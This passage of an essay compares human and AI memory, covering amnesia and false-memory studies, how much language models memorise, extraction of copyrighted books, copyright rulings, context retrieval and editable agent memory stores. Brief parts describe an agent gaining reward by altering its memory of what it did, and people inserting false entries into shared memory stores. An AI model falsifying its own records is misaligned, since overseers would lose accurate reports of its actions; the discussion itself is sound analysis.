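DR's case also bears on numerical identity. Her friend is astonished only because she assumes that DR went on the trip, and DR assumes it too. Read strictly, Locke's criterion implies that DR is not the person who went, which neither of them would accept. The elder sister's forgotten message raises the same problem.

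### Knowing oneself from facts

Someone with SDAM might still have faint episodic memories and use them without noticing. Patients with brain injuries provide a stricter test, because some have lost episodic memory almost completely.

The best-known person unable to relive any of his past is K.C., a Canadian who suffered severe brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. He kept much of his factual knowledge, including facts about his own life, but couldn't remember any event from it. His personality also changed. Endel Tulving later asked K.C. and his mother which adjectives in a series described him. K.C.'s answers were consistent across sessions and agreed fairly well with his mother's description of his personality since the accident. He must have learned about his new personality even though he couldn't remember anything he had done that revealed it.

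The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues found something similar in other patients. W.J., a student, hit her head and temporarily forgot everything that had happened since she started college some six months before. During the amnesia, she described her personality much as she did after recovering, and her description matched how she saw herself at college more closely than how she had been at school. D.B., a man in his seventies, lost his episodic memory after a heart attack starved his brain of oxygen. He described his own character much as his daughter did, but he could no longer describe hers accurately.

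These patients can't have answered questions about their own traits by recalling past events. The simplest explanation is that the brain stores summaries, such as "I am stubborn", which people can use without remembering the episodes behind them. D.B.'s case suggests that the brain may store these summaries separately from knowledge of other people.

People with HSAM presumably have summaries of this kind as well as memories of the events they summarize, so forming a summary probably doesn't require forgetting the events.

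A person's summary of who they are can go out of date. Klein and his colleagues studied K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease who described herself consistently, but as the person she had been before her illness. Her family saw someone quite different. Unlike K.C., she seemed unable to revise what she believed about herself.

Ticking adjectives that describe oneself tests only a small part of self-conception. Schechtman's theory is about a coherent life story, and a man can know that he is stubborn without being able to tell the story of his life. K.C. could recite facts about his past, but he could neither remember the previous day nor imagine what he might do the next, and he needed other people's help to live. The amnesia cases show that knowledge of one's traits can survive the loss of episodic memory, though much else that people value in a life may be lost.

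### Memories that don't feel like one's own

A man known as R.B. had nearly the opposite problem after a car hit him while he was cycling. For some months, he could remember events from before the accident, including where and when they happened and that he had been there, but the memories didn't feel like his. He told Klein that remembering a family day at the beach was like looking at a photograph of someone else's holiday. The feeling of ownership later returned.

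Klein and the philosopher Shaun Nichols published the case in 2012. They argued that memory normally represents a past event and also presents it as having happened to oneself. R.B. had lost only the second of these. They thought this second part explains why people have such a strong sense of being one and the same person as their earlier selves, however much they have changed.

R.B.'s case resembles quasi-memory, since he had accurate impressions of the past that didn't feel like his own. This makes Shoemaker's idea more psychologically plausible. Defenders of Schechtman might reply that R.B. still saw himself in the scenes, so his memories kept some connection to him. The evidence is also one man's description of a feeling, and he might have been describing a general sense of unreality, which can follow a head injury.

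Klein and Nichols claimed only to explain the sense of identity. R.B. never seriously doubted that he was the boy on the beach, and he could infer this from what he knew, as an agent can infer from its log that it deleted a file. If the feeling of ownership made him the same individual as the boy, he would have stopped being that individual when the car hit him and become him again some months later. It is far more plausible that he was the same person throughout and had temporarily lost one of the ways people usually know this about themselves.

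The feeling isn't a reliable guide either. Some people with HSAM in Patihis's study remembered news footage that doesn't exist, and they presumably felt that they had watched it.

### When relatives say that someone has changed

Other people also judge whether someone is still the same person. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the psychologist Nina Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives and partners of people with one of three diseases. Alzheimer's disease severely damages memory. Frontotemporal dementia often changes behaviour and moral character while leaving memory relatively intact, at least early on. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly impairs movement. Strohminger and Nichols asked how much the patient still seemed like the same person underneath, whether the patient seemed like a stranger, and how much the patient's memory, personality and moral traits, such as honesty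 and kindness, had changed.

Relatives saw the greatest change in identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia and the least in those with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Across the diseases, changes in moral traits were by far the best predictor of whether a patient seemed like a different person. Memory loss had no measurable effect once Strohminger and Nichols accounted for the other changes. The more a patient seemed like someone else, the more the relationship had deteriorated.

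This is strong evidence that memory matters less to how people see one another than philosophers have traditionally thought. A man who forgets his wedding but is as gentle as ever may still seem like himself, whereas if he becomes cruel he may not, even with a perfect memory of it. But these were relatives' judgments, and the patients themselves might have given memory more importance. The relatives also had to estimate changes over several years, and a woman who feels that her husband has become a stranger may judge his character more harshly because of it.

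The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that studies like this one measure similarity, which people often express in the language of identity. A woman who says that her husband isn't the man she married still visits him in hospital because he is her husband. If Starmans and Bloom are right, Strohminger and Nichols found which changes make someone seem deeply altered, but not which changes people believe would end that person's existence. To find that out, researchers would have to ask questions whose answers depend on whether the patient is the same person, such as whether he still owns his house or should still answer for a crime he committed before he fell ill.

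## How much machine memory loses

Even people with HSAM forget a good deal. Machines lose information too, although writers who contrast them with people usually assume that they forget nothing. A computer can keep a file unchanged for years, but an AI agent also depends on a model's weights and its current input. Weights, input and files lose information in different ways.

### What the weights have room for

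During training, a model gets a passage of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. These adjustments are all that remains of the passage in the model. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, explain that weights hold statistical relationships rather than database entries, but that for some passages these relationships are strong enough for the model to reproduce the wording.

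Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much exact information weights can hold. They treated memory as a saving in space. If a model can predict parts of a text, a person with access to the model needs fewer bits to write the text down. The amount memorised is then

M = H(text) − H(text | model)

where H(text) is the number of bits needed to write the text from scratch and H(text | model) is the number still needed with the model's help.

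A model trained on ordinary English could save space by learning how English works. To rule this out, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, which comes to 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The researchers gave each model more and more strings until the total it had memorised stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers). At that rate, a model with a million parameters can memorise about 5,100 strings.

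Estimates of how much a model can store depend on the test. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter, from models that learned invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives only about 0.8 bits for models that learned random labels. More precise weights add little capacity. When Morris and colleagues stored each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

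They mention one model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. By their estimate, its capacity is

8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits

By this estimate, the weights can hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. If each token carries 2 bits after good compression, the training text contains 30 trillion bits, about a thousand times what the weights can hold. This is a large extrapolation, since the largest model in the random-string tests had about 20 million parameters. But even if the true capacity were ten times higher, the model would have to lose about 99% of the exact wording. It also needs some of its capacity for grammar and general knowledge.

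By the same arithmetic, this model can't keep everything it was trained on, but it has room for any particular book. At 2 bits per token, a novel of 120,000 tokens takes up 240,000 bits, so the model could hold about 120,000 such novels if it held nothing else.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they had no room for more. Given still more text, the models memorised less of each passage and began to generalise, getting better at predicting new ones. This is consistent with the idea of Borges's narrator that thinking requires forgetting, but it doesn't show that a model with unlimited room would have failed to generalise. A larger collection of text is also a better basis for learning general patterns, and the nearest-neighbour rule generalises while keeping every example.

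### Books that come out nearly whole

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for 200 particular books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters along and did it again, until they reached the end of the book. The probability is a product:

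p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of one correct token, given all the tokens before it. If every factor is 99%, the model reproduces the whole passage about 60% of the time, but at 90% it does so only about once in 200 attempts. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if p, the probability of reproducing all of it, was at least 0.1%. Even this low threshold requires an average probability of about 87% for each token.

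Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages in the larger collection from which the books came, but practically all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages it would reproduce at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and those it would reproduce at least 1% of the time covered 91%. Passages meeting the 1% threshold covered 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta. Starting from the first few words of the Harry Potter book, the model produced a near-perfect copy of the whole book.

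Lucky guessing can't explain this. When Cooper and colleagues tested the model on a novel published after its training data ended, the only text they could extract was the copyright notice and some popular quotations. No other passage had even a 10⁻¹³% chance of being generated.

Prompting with longer openings, of up to 800 tokens, recovered more of the books. Some of what a model seems to have lost may therefore still be stored but out of reach of a short prompt, like the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's pupils missed at first. But the improvement levelled off, and parts of some books were never recovered. Those parts may be missing from the weights, or they may need a prompt that nobody has tried.

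Researchers don't fully understand why a model memorises one book and not another. Repetition in the training text probably explains much of this, since websites quote and copy popular books. When Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their training text and trained models on enough of it, the models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. Cooper and colleagues chose half of their books deliberately, many because they were popular, so their results can't be used to estimate what share of all books a model remembers.

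Commercial systems have memorised books too. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of these systems in *Extracting books from production language models* and recovered a few books nearly whole, though most of their experiments recovered 10% or less of a book.

### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

Courts have had to decide whether a model that can reproduce a work contains a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper point out that if it does, anyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, even if they never ask the model for the work.

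On 11 November 2025, a German court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* that two OpenAI models contained song lyrics in reproducible form and that this was copying. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued over nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that the models could reproduce large parts of the lyrics almost word for word when asked something as simple as what a song's chorus was. OpenAI argued that its models reflect patterns in the whole dataset and don't store particular texts. The court held that numerical probabilities can record a work as well as any other technical form can, and that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were.

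A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against the model's developer, Stability AI. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) quotes the judge as saying "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy". She described them as the product of patterns and features learned during training.

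These rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had seen the models output the lyrics. In London, Getty had dropped its claims about training and about the pictures Stability's generator produced by the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that the training seemed to have taken place outside the UK, and that Stability had agreed to block the prompts in dispute. The judge's finding therefore isn't evidence that image models never store pictures. In 2023 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and his colleagues recovered about a hundred training pictures from an early version of Stable Diffusion, after trying 350,000 of the most duplicated ones.

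A model that stores statistical patterns can also be storing a lyric. A pattern that makes each word of the lyric nearly certain, given the words before it, is a way of storing that lyric.

Neither ruling is final. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says Getty is asking the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable. OpenAI has also appealed. In April, Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported that the company says the Munich court misunderstood how models work. OpenAI's appeal was still undecided on 31 July 2026, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno*.

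On that day the same Munich chamber ruled largely for GEMA against Suno, a music generator, and that judgment is not final either. DATEV's *Urteil-GEMA-gegen-SUNO* says that GEMA had entered each song's lyrics, style and title but nothing about its melody, harmony or rhythm. The court again found that the model contained reproductions. The European Court of Justice may settle some of this. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court, in the OpenAI case, pointed to a Hungarian case before that court.

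American courts had not yet decided the question when Lemley and Cooper wrote. They expect courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if people can easily extract it, which they find unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases. Such a test may be workable law, but it equates what a model has stored with what a simple question brings out.

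### New training over old

Weights can also lose what they once held. In its simplest form, each step of training changes them by the rule

w ← w − η ∇E(w)

where E is the model's error on the current examples, ∇E is the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Earlier examples don't appear in the rule, so nothing in it protects what the model learned from them.

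Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, and answers a question with inputs x and y by calculating ax + by. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with a = 1 and b = 1. It is then trained to answer 3 when x is 1 and y is 0. Only a affects that answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b unchanged. The model now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old one is 3 + 1 = 4. Two weights are enough to answer both correctly, with a = 3 and b = −1, but the new training didn't include the old question, so it never adjusted b.

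The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated this in 1989 with a small network that learned first to add one to single digits, and then to add two. After one round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. A common remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which would also have fixed the model with two weights.

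Large language models can forget less severely. In 2022 Kushal Tirumala and colleagues added a set of passages to a model's training data, then continued training it on other text. The model's memory of the passages fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero, and larger models kept more. The curve roughly resembles Ebbinghaus's, but it plots memory against further training instead of time.

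Some of what later training seems to have overwritten may still be in the model. Shengyuan Hu and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model trained to suppress text from the Harry Potter books could again produce passages word for word after further training on general information about the series. Ebbinghaus relearned his lists faster than he had first learned them, which supports the same kind of inference about human memory.

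### Text in the current input

Text in the context window is exact. If the elder sister pastes in all the messages from the quarrel over the house, every word is available to the model. It still has to pick out the few words that matter, using a mechanism called attention, which gives each token in the input a share of influence on the next one. In a simplified case, one relevant token has a score of s and n irrelevant tokens have a score of 0. The relevant token's share is then

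eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If the relevant token's score, s, is 8, then eˢ is about 2,980. That token gets about 75% of the influence among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 3% among 100,000. A wrong passage that also scored 8 would get as large a share as the right one, even in a short input. Real models use many attention calculations at once and learn to sharpen the scores, so their accuracy may fall much more slowly than this share.

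A language model can be less accurate when the answer is in the middle of its input. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, questions with 20 documents each, one of which contained the answer. The model got about 76% right when that document came first, 54% when it was in the middle, and 56% when the model was given no documents.

Later models became very good at finding a sentence that shares words with the question. Ali Modarressi and colleagues therefore removed the shared words in their 2025 test, NoLiMa. For example, the text might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might ask which character has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half as high as they did on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

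These models are now old, and newer ones do better on similar tasks. One current test, MRCR, uses a long invented conversation in which a user repeatedly asks for pieces of writing. In a hard version, eight of the requests are identical, and the model has to reproduce, for example, the reply to the third. The score measures how closely its answer matches that reply. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its own model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on this version with conversations of up to a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for its earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. The input contains the correct reply in full, so the remaining errors come from failing to find it or to reproduce it exactly.

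Besides length, outdated facts in the input can also reduce accuracy. When Li and Li left such facts in, accuracy fell sharply, even though they limited the selected records to 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. The change may also have affected which facts their software extracted, so the outdated facts in the input may not explain the whole drop. Still, a short input with two plausible answers can be harder to use than a long input with only one.

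Text that no longer fits in the window is lost to the model at once, unless the software has saved it elsewhere.

### Records that exist but don't come back

An archive outside the model can keep the old messages for decades without changing a letter. Three more things have to go right for the elder sister to get an answer from it.

First, the software has to write an entry that contains what she will later want to know. Many systems search extracted facts instead of the original text. An entry such as "argued with sister about house sale" leaves out the word "greedy", the kind of loss that Rusu and colleagues found.

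Second, the search has to rank that entry highly enough. A search for shared words may not match "When did my sister insult me?" to a message that reads "You were always greedy". Searching by similarity of meaning helps, but years of arguments about money will all look similar. The search can also usually pass on only a limited amount of text. Li and Li's software skips any entry that would take the selection over its limit of 2,048 tokens.

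Third, the model has to read the entry correctly. It may attribute the insult to the wrong sister or mistake an old address for the current one.

LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used test of this process. It has 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant, each about 115,000 tokens long in the standard version. The questions test whether a system can extract a fact, combine information from several sessions, reason about dates, keep up with changed facts, and decline to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer.

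Li and Li (2026) found that their full system correctly answered 73 of the 78 questions about changed facts with GPT-5.6-Luna, the best of the four models they tried. It answered 64 correctly when it had to extract facts without knowing the question. Most working systems have to do this because they write memory entries long before anyone asks about them.

Even 73 out of 78 is a generous measure of memory. Li and Li used a version of the test that supplies only the sessions containing the evidence, so their system never had to find those sessions among dozens of others. The score also covers only one of the benchmark's five abilities. In their main experiment, average accuracy across three sets of questions ranged from 67% to 87% depending on the model, with the same source histories and method.

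The effect of several small losses is easy to underestimate. If each probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, then

P(right answer) = P(written) × P(found) × P(used)

Suppose the archive is perfect, the entry contains the needed detail 95% of the time, the search finds it 85% of the time, and the model uses it correctly 95% of the time. These numbers are invented for illustration. The agent then answers correctly

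0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 77%

of the time, though it has lost nothing from storage. If a question needs three separate records, and the chances of writing and finding each are independent, the rate falls to

(0.95 × 0.85)³ × 0.95 ≈ 50%

Better storage can't improve either figure, because storage is already perfect. Perfect search would raise the first figure from 77% to 90%, while perfect reading would raise it only to 81%.

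Real failures are not fully independent. A badly worded search may miss all three records at once, while finding one may lead to the others. Storing a fact in two separate entries also helps. If their chances of retrieval were independent, at least one would reach the model about 96% of the time.

These losses matter for Locke's criterion because Reid's contradiction still applies to an agent that has a complete log but finds the right record only 85% of the time. The agent might remember deleting a file when asked on Monday, but not when the question is worded differently on Tuesday.

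Most of these failures are cases of inaccessibility, however, and an exact archive gives an agent ways to recover information that people often lack. The elder sister can reword her question, search by date or scroll through the messages herself, and she will eventually find the word if it is there. But if the software kept only its own summary of the messages, no search will recover the word.

People tend to lose access to memories as time passes, but age has no effect on an exact record. It can still become harder to find as similar records accumulate, much as Langland-Hassan's memory of his first bowl of oatmeal was lost among memories of later ones.

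| Kind of memory | What it stores exactly | What it loses | What errors look like | Is the loss gradual, as in people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric (weights) | Very little; a few often-repeated texts come close | Most of the wording of the training text, and some earlier learning if training continues | Fluent text that departs from the original | Often, during further training; the weights don't change once training stops |
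| Contextual (current input) | All the text in the window | Reliable use of the text as it gets longer or contains similar passages | An answer taken from the wrong passage or an outdated one | Use declines gradually with length; text beyond the window's limit disappears at once |
| Retrieved (outside records) | The original messages, if the system keeps them | Details missing from entries, and entries that the search misses or the model misreads | A claim that no record exists, or an exact quotation from the wrong conversation | Not with age alone; access can worsen as similar records accumulate, and deletion is sudden |

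## Memory that others can edit and copy

An exact archive can keep a message for decades, but it also lets someone change one word and leave the rest unchanged. The elder sister could open her assistant's notes on the quarrel over the house and replace "greedy" with "careful". From then on, the assistant would read that her sister had called her careful. She could also copy the notes to another company's assistant, so two systems would have them.

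### What users and companies can do

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, saves what it remembers about a user under separate topics. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the user can read, edit or delete each topic, and a correction applies to every later conversation. Pausing memory keeps the entries but stops Claude from using them, while resetting it deletes them permanently. Pausing and resetting match the two kinds of forgetting, inaccessibility and erasure.

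ChatGPT offers a similar choice for single items. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a piece of information less often but leaves the source in place. To remove the information, a user has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned it, and then check her files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The summary ChatGPT shows her omits some of what it can draw on, so she can't tell from it whether anything is left.

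Employers and parents have some control too. The owner of a business account can switch off Claude's memory for everyone on it. While memory is off, members' entries still exist, but members can't see or delete them. Owners can't read or edit what Claude remembers about an individual member. A parent can manage some memory settings on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account.

Users can also move what an assistant remembers about them to a competitor. Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* provides a prompt to paste into another assistant, asking it to list everything it has stored about the user, in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and may drop personal details unrelated to work. Anthropic calls the feature experimental. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes the same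 method for Gemini, which also accepts uploads of a user's full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude.

An uploaded history contains the original words, while a pasted list contains only what the other model wrote when asked what it remembered, which may be incomplete or wrong. Both methods copy the user's memories without removing anything from the old assistant.

Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes memory stores, which are collections of text documents that an agent reads and writes as files. A developer can fill a store before any agent has run, correct it later, and attach it to many sessions. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* adds that several agents can work on one store at the same time. An agent can therefore begin its first task with memories of what other agents did, or of events that never happened.

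### How an edit disappears

Suppose the assistant's file says "greedy" on Monday, and the elder sister changes it to "careful" on Tuesday. On Wednesday the software copies the new text into the model's input. The model's weights have not changed since Monday and contain nothing about the quarrel, so the model has the same information it would have had if the younger sister had really said "careful".

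The old version may survive elsewhere, such as in the chat where the elder sister first described the quarrel. If a search returns that chat, the model will have two conflicting accounts but no indication that one of them comes from an edit.

A record of provenance could show an AI system who changed its memory. On Anthropic's platform for developers, every change to a memory creates a new version that nobody can rewrite, and Anthropic records who made the change at the time. The platform may delete old versions after 30 days, though it keeps the recent versions of any memory still in use. A developer can also remove the content of an old version, for example if it contains a leaked password, while keeping the record of who changed what and when.

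This history is more useful to the developer than to the agent. The developer can retrieve it with a separate request, but the agent reads the current files, so it learns about an edit only if somebody tells it or gives it access to the history. Business users have less information about edits, because Anthropic's audit log doesn't include members' changes to their own memories. OpenAI offers a version history for saved memories on some plans.

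A simpler check uses a hash, a short code computed from a text, which almost certainly changes if even one letter of the text changes. An agent with Monday's hash could tell on Wednesday that the file had changed, though not how or why. But if the person who edited the file also replaced the hash with a matching one, the agent would find nothing wrong. Whether the agent can detect an edit therefore depends on who the designers allow to change each record.

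How much a memory should be trusted also depends on where it came from. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* argues that an agent should treat its own observations differently from reports by untrusted agents. Anyone who can write to a store can also insert false or harmful entries on purpose. Even a complete history shows only who wrote an entry and when, not whether it is true. The elder sister may have changed "greedy" to "careful" because the insult hurt, or because she reread the message and found she had been wrong about it.

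### Editing a human memory

People's memories also change after the event, and the brain keeps no record of the earlier versions. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, notes evidence that recalling a memory makes it temporarily unstable, so the brain has to store it again. Other people can influence what it stores.

In 2015 the psychologists Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that they had led students to remember crimes they had never committed. They asked caregivers about real events from the students' early teens, then interviewed each student three times, about a week apart, about one real event and one invented event. For 30 of the students, the invented event was a theft or an assault that had led to contact with the police. The interviewer mixed in true details from the caregivers and encouraged the students to picture the event.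 Shaw and Porter judged that 21 of the 30, or 70%, had formed a false memory of the crime.

Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek disputed this figure in 2018, arguing that Shaw and Porter had counted students who came to believe the event had happened, or guessed at how it might have gone, without remembering it. Using a method that separates false beliefs from false memories, they estimated that 26% to 30% of the participants still remembered an event that had never happened. Shaw defended her scoring in a reply. Researchers have only a person's words to go on, and someone who says "I must have thrown the rock" may be remembering it or inferring it.

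A chatbot can have a similar effect. In 2024 Samantha Chan and colleagues showed 200 people a short video of a robbery. Some then answered questions from a chatbot that ran on a large language model. Others answered the same questions on a form or from a scripted chatbot, and a control group answered none. Five of the questions were misleading. One mentioned the robbers' car, though they had arrived on foot. When somebody accepted a false detail, the language-model chatbot tended to confirm it and add to it.

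This chatbot misled people in 36.4% of their answers to the misleading questions. They formed about three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the people who used the form, and the number had not fallen a week later. The participants watched strangers in a video, so the result may not apply to events that matter to them. But it suggests an edited record could change its owner's memory too. If the elder sister keeps asking her assistant about the quarrel and it keeps telling her that her sister said "careful", she may eventually remember it that way.

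### What remains different

These studies show that other people can interfere with human memories as well as machine ones. One difference is that files can be edited more precisely. Someone editing a file can change a single word and leave the rest alone. Shaw and Porter's interviewers, by contrast, needed three meetings, failed with some students, and could not control which details the other students added.

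A developer who edits a shared memory store changes what every agent attached to it will read. Propaganda can mislead millions of people, but they have their own memories of the events it describes, and some of them will object.

Edits to machine memory are not clearly harder to detect than edits to human memory. Neither a person nor a machine can recognise a false memory just by examining it. A person usually has other evidence, such as friends she told at the time, and anyone trying to deceive her would have to deal with all of it. An agent may have no evidence outside a single memory store. But if it can consult a protected version history, it is better placed than any person to discover that somebody has changed its memory.

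An employer also can't delete what a person remembers, and a court can order a witness not to talk about something but can't order her to forget it. Deleting an AI assistant's memories is normal, and for good reason, since much of what an assistant stores is about its user. That reason is weaker for records of what the assistant itself did and for records about other people. The younger sister, for example, can't see or correct what the elder sister's assistant has stored about her.

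Two people who live through the same quarrel remember it differently from the start, but copies of a memory store begin exactly alike, which raises the problem of duplicates that troubled Locke's theory of personal identity. When several agents share one store, each can read what the others have written, and may mistake their actions for its own unless the entries show which session they came from.

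### Who may change the record

DeChant would give users almost complete control over an agent's memories and the agent almost none. People should be able to understand the memories, add or delete them, and detach them from the rest of the system. Once a memory has formed, the agent should not be able to change it.

A user might want to delete a memory to protect her privacy or a trade secret. DeChant would also let her add episodes that the agent never experienced. If agents plan by recombining past episodes, as people seem to, an invented episode could serve as an example or a warning. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner go next door to borrow sugar. When somebody later asks it to bake cookies, it walks into the neighbour's flat because it never understood that the owner had asked permission. Under DeChant's rules, the owner could delete that memory or add one in which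 the robot knocks and waits.

DeChant argues against letting agents edit their memories. If the people training an agent reward it for good performance, and measure this by what it reports from memory, the agent could get more reward by changing its memory of what it did than by doing better.

This is a good reason to keep a record that the agent can't alter, but not to forbid all editing. Systems such as FadeMem merge and weaken entries all the time, and agents on Anthropic's platform can rewrite their stores by default. The platform also keeps earlier versions, so an agent can tidy its notes without falsifying their history as long as those versions last.

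Giving users this much control can conflict with another of DeChant's aims, which is for memories to help people monitor agents and explain their actions. That requires an accurate account of what each agent did. A user could delete an episode to hide an instruction she had given, and an agent with an invented episode might report it as fact. Labelling invented episodes as examples would prevent honest mistakes but not deliberate deception.

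### Which copy may carry on

Rules about editing don't settle what should happen when somebody moves or copies a whole agent. In *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) define a persistent agent by its identity record, its private memory, and a "body" of code that includes its tools and policies. They treat the language model, the server and the chat application as replaceable.

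Two copies of these three things would have the same name and the same memories. Zhao and Zhao answer that "copying memory does not copy authority", so only the copy with authority to continue may act as the agent and finish its tasks.

When someone moves an agent to another computer, the old installation stops taking work, and the software locks it. The software then saves the agent's state, checks it and loads it into the new installation. After further checks, the new installation receives a higher authority number than the old one. Programs that follow the rules reject requests with an outdated number, so they will refuse requests from the old computer if it comes back online and tries to finish a task.

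Zhao and Zhao tested this on an established agent, which they moved from a laptop to a desktop and back. They then switched it from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, and from Slack to Telegram. Its identity record, its memory and the labels of 22 past tasks survived. In a separate series of simple arithmetic tasks, all five round trips between two systems succeeded on the first attempt, with a human operator supervising.

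The locks don't stop a copy that ignores them. Someone with a stolen copy and working passwords could run a second agent, and the services it logged in to would have to block it. When an agent moves between computers, people also have to make sure only one installation is active.

Zhao and Zhao say they use "identity" only in a functional sense, and their rules leave the philosophical question open. If an operator had activated a different copy with the same memories, that copy would have been the authorised continuation. Similarly, a will can settle who owns a house without making the heir the same person as the one who died.

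Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a January 2026 document describing the character and values the company wants Claude to have, notes that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as several instances at once. It encourages Claude to explore what memory and continuity mean for an entity like itself, without assuming that its case must be like a human's. It also notes that copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and their mistakes can add up.

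Zhao and Zhao's paper is about an agent that remained the same agent when its model changed from Codex to Claude, because its memory and code carried over. The constitution is instead about Claude in all its instances, whatever memories each one has.

### What users recognise

Users may judge identity by other criteria. In *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, Ru (2026) asks what makes someone who has lived with a robot for years recognise it as "this particular agent". Ru proposes three kinds of information: how the robot looks, sounds and moves; how it usually behaves; and its history with the user. Some details matter much more than others, so an owner might accept a new shell but not a new voice.

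A memory can therefore matter to the user even if it doesn't help with any task. Ru gives the example of a system that compresses a shared experience into "the user likes to be comforted". This keeps the fact but loses the history of how the user and the system arrived at that way of comforting.

On Ru's account, a change in the robot's provenance can affect the user's judgment only if she learns or suspects that it happened. She might accept a robot as her old one if she believes a technician repaired it, but not if she believes it is a copy made after the old one stopped working. A company could therefore keep her believing it is the same robot by not telling her about the replacement, so her belief is poor evidence of what happened.

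Ru presents these ideas as conjectures, and the existing evidence is indirect. In a short 2013 experiment, Ruth Aylett and colleagues found that an artificial companion's memory of earlier interactions affected how competent people thought it was after it moved to a new body. Memory alone was not enough to give people a strong sense that it was the same companion. However, a few minutes of shared history may be too little to show the effects of years of interaction.

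Ru describes a 2026 study of AI updates by De Freitas and colleagues, who analysed 54,861 online posts and ran seven surveys with 1,452 people. The posts were about the companion app Replika's removal of intimate features and OpenAI's launch of GPT-5. After both changes, posts became more negative, and more people wrote about loss or wanted the old version back.

The study didn't test how people would judge an assistant after somebody had edited or copied its memory. Grief over an update may also mean only that the companion has changed, as Starmans and Bloom argued about the relatives of people with dementia. Researchers could survey people more directly by describing two robots with copies of the same memories and asking which should keep a promise the original made.

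### More humanlike, or only more orderly?

Even for an agent with sole control over its memories and no copies running, the ability to check where each memory came from wouldn't make its persistence more like a person's, because people often lose track of where their memories came from. The witnesses in Chan's experiment took details from a chatbot and later remembered them as part of the video. An agent with a complete history of its memories would have an advantage over people, because it would be harder to deceive in this way.

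Sole control of its memory would bring the agent closer to a person, though people don't fully control their own memories either. They can't delete the worst ones at will, and others can change them by talking. But Shaw and Porter's students had to listen, imagine the crime and accept the suggestion before they could remember it. Someone who edits the agent's memory file changes what it will believe about its past without the agent taking any part. If others could influence its memories only by telling it things it could weigh and reject, they would be open to interference in much the same way as a person's.

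The absence of copies would also be humanlike. But while humans need no rule against copying because nobody can copy a person, the files would still be easy to copy, so people would have to keep following a rule against it.

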